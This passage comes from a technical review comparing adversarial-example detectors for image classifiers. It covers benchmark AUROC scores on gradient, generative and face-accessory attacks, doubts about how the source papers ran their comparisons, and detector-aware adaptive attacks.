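The way EPS-AD compares images would then favour the attacker. It ranks an input by the average distance between its EPS vector and those of the reference images. Suppose the reference vectors all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, as vectors with many entries tend to do. Any two of them are about 1.41 apart, but a cleaned-up image whose EPS vector had length 0.5 would be only about 1.12 from each of them. The detector would therefore rate it as more typical than a real photograph. The trained kernel complicates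 the actual calculation, but it too is tuned to detect FGSM noise, and an image with less noise than usual could be classified as natural.

DIRE's results partly fit this explanation. DIRE uses a diffusion model in the opposite way to EPS-AD, flagging images that the model can reproduce easily, and it scores 0.914 on Diff-PGD. However, it does about as well on the GAN attacks. A more direct test would pass natural photographs through the diffusion model without attacking them. If EPS-AD also rated the resulting images as more natural than the originals, the attack itself would not be responsible.

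The GAN results follow a different pattern. EPS-AD still scores 0.967 on CDA. According to Wang and colleagues, CDA spreads its noise more evenly over the image than the other generative attacks do. That makes its noise more like the gradient-based noise the kernel was trained on.

SPAD's scores vary much less, from 0.886 to 0.939. They are lower than its scores on gradient-based attacks but still far above chance, so they contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that images from generative models evade all existing detectors. Perturbation Forgery scores 0.034 to 0.061 higher than SPAD.

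An ablation suggests that SPAD and Perturbation Forgery succeed here partly because both use the Sobel filter, which picks out pixels with sharp detail. Perturbation Forgery confines its training noise to those pixels, and SPAD uses the filter to decide where its colour patches go. When Wang and colleagues left the filter out, Perturbation Forgery's score fell to 0.523 on Diff-Attack and 0.555 on Diff-PGD. Leaving out either of the two methods that find important regions lowered the scores by at most 0.02.

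### Faces, stickers and glasses

The attacks in the face tests targeted ArcFace. TIPIM is the gradient-based attack designed to protect privacy, and the other three alter an accessory on the face. The scores are again AUROC.

| Attack | LID | LiBRe | SPAD | EPS-AD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPIM | 0.697 | 0.535 | 0.926 | 0.965 | 0.989 |
| Stickers | 0.510 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
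| Glasses | 0.647 | 0.814 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| Masks | 0.532 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.958 | 1.000 |

LID performs close to chance on stickers and masks, although these change far more of the picture than a perturbation of 4/255 does, so a large visible change doesn't guarantee a high local dimension. A sticker may move a face into a region where real faces of another person lie, much as a high-confidence C&W example can land inside the wrong class.

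Excluding LID's results on stickers and masks, LiBRe has both the lowest and the highest score among the four detectors on faces with TIPIM and masks. Its 0.535 on TIPIM is surprising because Deng and colleagues had reported averages of at least 0.998 on faces for nine other gradient-based attacks.

EPS-AD scores at least 0.926 in these tests, even though its kernel was not trained on stickers or glasses. Its failure on Diff-PGD is therefore not due to a general weakness against attacks unlike FGSM.

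Perturbation Forgery's near-perfect scores on accessories raise the same doubts as SPAD's. The detector may be picking up traces of digital editing, and it may give false alarms on people wearing ordinary glasses or masks.

Of the four detectors, only SPAD was included in the tests of GAN attacks on faces. It scored 0.966 on Adv-Makeup and 0.897 on AMT-GAN, while Perturbation Forgery scored 0.976 and 0.922. The photographs for Adv-Makeup came from the Makeup collection, which has only 635 images.

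### Doubts about the comparison

Wang and colleagues probably reused several of the face results from the 2023 paper, since SPAD's scores on the three accessories and both GAN attacks match to three decimal places. But the 2023 paper gives VGGFace2 as the source of the accessory photographs, while Wang and colleagues give LFW. If they did reuse the scores, one of the two papers names the wrong dataset.

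In the supplement's table for CIFAR-10, SPAD scores 0.9951 on BIM, 0.9938 on PGD, 0.9952 on DIM, 0.9966 on MIM and 0.9985 on NIM. Wang and colleagues report exactly the same five scores for their own detector, starting from FGSM, in a chart of how the choice of initial attack affects Perturbation Forgery. One set is almost certainly mislabeled. This hardly changes the comparison, since both detectors score above 0.99, but it is a reason not to give much weight to small differences.

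It is also unclear what "unseen" means for LID, which needs attack examples for training. One version of the paper says that LID, unlike the other detectors, had seen every attack in training. The latest version calls all the attacks unseen but reports the same scores for LID. Those scores are also close to what Zhang and colleagues got on BIM and PGD when they trained LID on each attack in turn. So LID was probably trained on the attacks it faced, and its scores overstate how well it would detect new ones.

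EPS-AD also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues used its developers' published models with a kernel trained on FGSM examples. BIM, PGD and MIM were therefore unseen only in a narrow sense. The same applies to Perturbation Forgery, which takes its initial noise from FGSM. Diff-PGD is a better test of detection without prior examples, and the two detectors differ by 0.77 on it.

SPAD uses landmarks to place its colour patches on faces, but ImageNet100 consists of general photographs, and Wang and colleagues do not explain what replaced the landmarks. The 2023 version of SPAD for general images left the patches out. On faces, though, SPAD's noise patterns alone were poor at detecting GAN attacks, so a detector without patches seems unlikely to have reached 0.89 on Diff-PGD. The 2024 tests may have used some other version of the patches.

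None of these tests included harmless noise, which Long and colleagues had used as a control for LiBRe in the same year. The tests therefore cannot show whether Perturbation Forgery also mistakes such noise for an attack.

### The limits of Perturbation Forgery

The supplement reports detection rates as well as AUROC for Perturbation Forgery. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method detected between 97.6% and 98.7% of the images from each gradient-based attack. At these rates, if 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

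It does worse on attacks weaker than the noise it was trained on. With initial noise at 4/255, its AUROC against PGD at 2/255 was 0.955 on CIFAR-10 and 0.951 on ImageNet100. Training on noise of both strengths raised these scores to about 0.99. A detector trained at 2/255 still worked well on attacks of up to 8/255, so the weaker noise is the safer choice if in doubt.

A change of dataset is harder to handle. After training only on CIFAR-10, the detector scored between 0.398 and 0.428 on ImageNet100. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and blur when enlarged, so a detector trained only on them might misclassify the sharp detail in a normal photograph as noise. However, the estimate of FGSM noise did transfer. With noise estimated on CIFAR-10 and training images from ImageNet100, the detector scored at least 0.987. The defender therefore mainly needs natural images like those the system will receive.

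Several settings also need tuning, and Wang and colleagues call finding good values a major limitation. The size of the random changes to the Gaussian made little difference against PGD, but the mask thresholds mattered much more against M3D and Diff-PGD. A defender with no examples of generative attacks would have little basis for choosing those thresholds, which weakens the claim that the method works on unseen attacks.

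### Attackers who target the detector

Wang and colleagues call some of the attacks in their comparison adaptive, including AutoAttack. In this field, "adaptive" usually describes an attack that takes the detector into account, but AutoAttack targets only the classifier. The paper may use the word because parts of AutoAttack adjust their step size as they run.

The paper's only detector-aware test was of Perturbation Forgery, on CIFAR-10. The AUROC fell to about 0.91, from above 0.99 against attackers who did not know about the detector. The attack gave a single fixed weight to evading the detector. If this weight is too small, the attack does little to evade the detector, and if it is too large, the image may no longer fool the classifier. A search over several weights could have found a more effective attack, so 0.91 is best read as an upper limit on how well the detector withstands this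 kind of attacker. The AUROC also doesn't show how many images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

Rojas ran a more thorough test on LID. The attack used PGD with a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 26/255, and maximised the classifier's loss minus the suspicion score times a weight. Rojas tried twelve weights between 0 and 10. An attack counted as successful only if the image fooled the classifier and passed a detector whose threshold flagged 10% of natural images.

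The attack failed against LID on MNIST, but it succeeded almost every time on SVHN and had a very high success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN results contradict Ma and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge of LID does not help an attacker. Their attack also tried to keep the perturbation small, so their test was probably weak.

The other detectors in the thesis did little better. The proposed detector limited the attacker to about 20% success on SVHN, but it failed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as did the Mahalanobis detector. The attack used 20 steps and no random restarts, and Rojas notes that more steps or restarts might raise its success rate.
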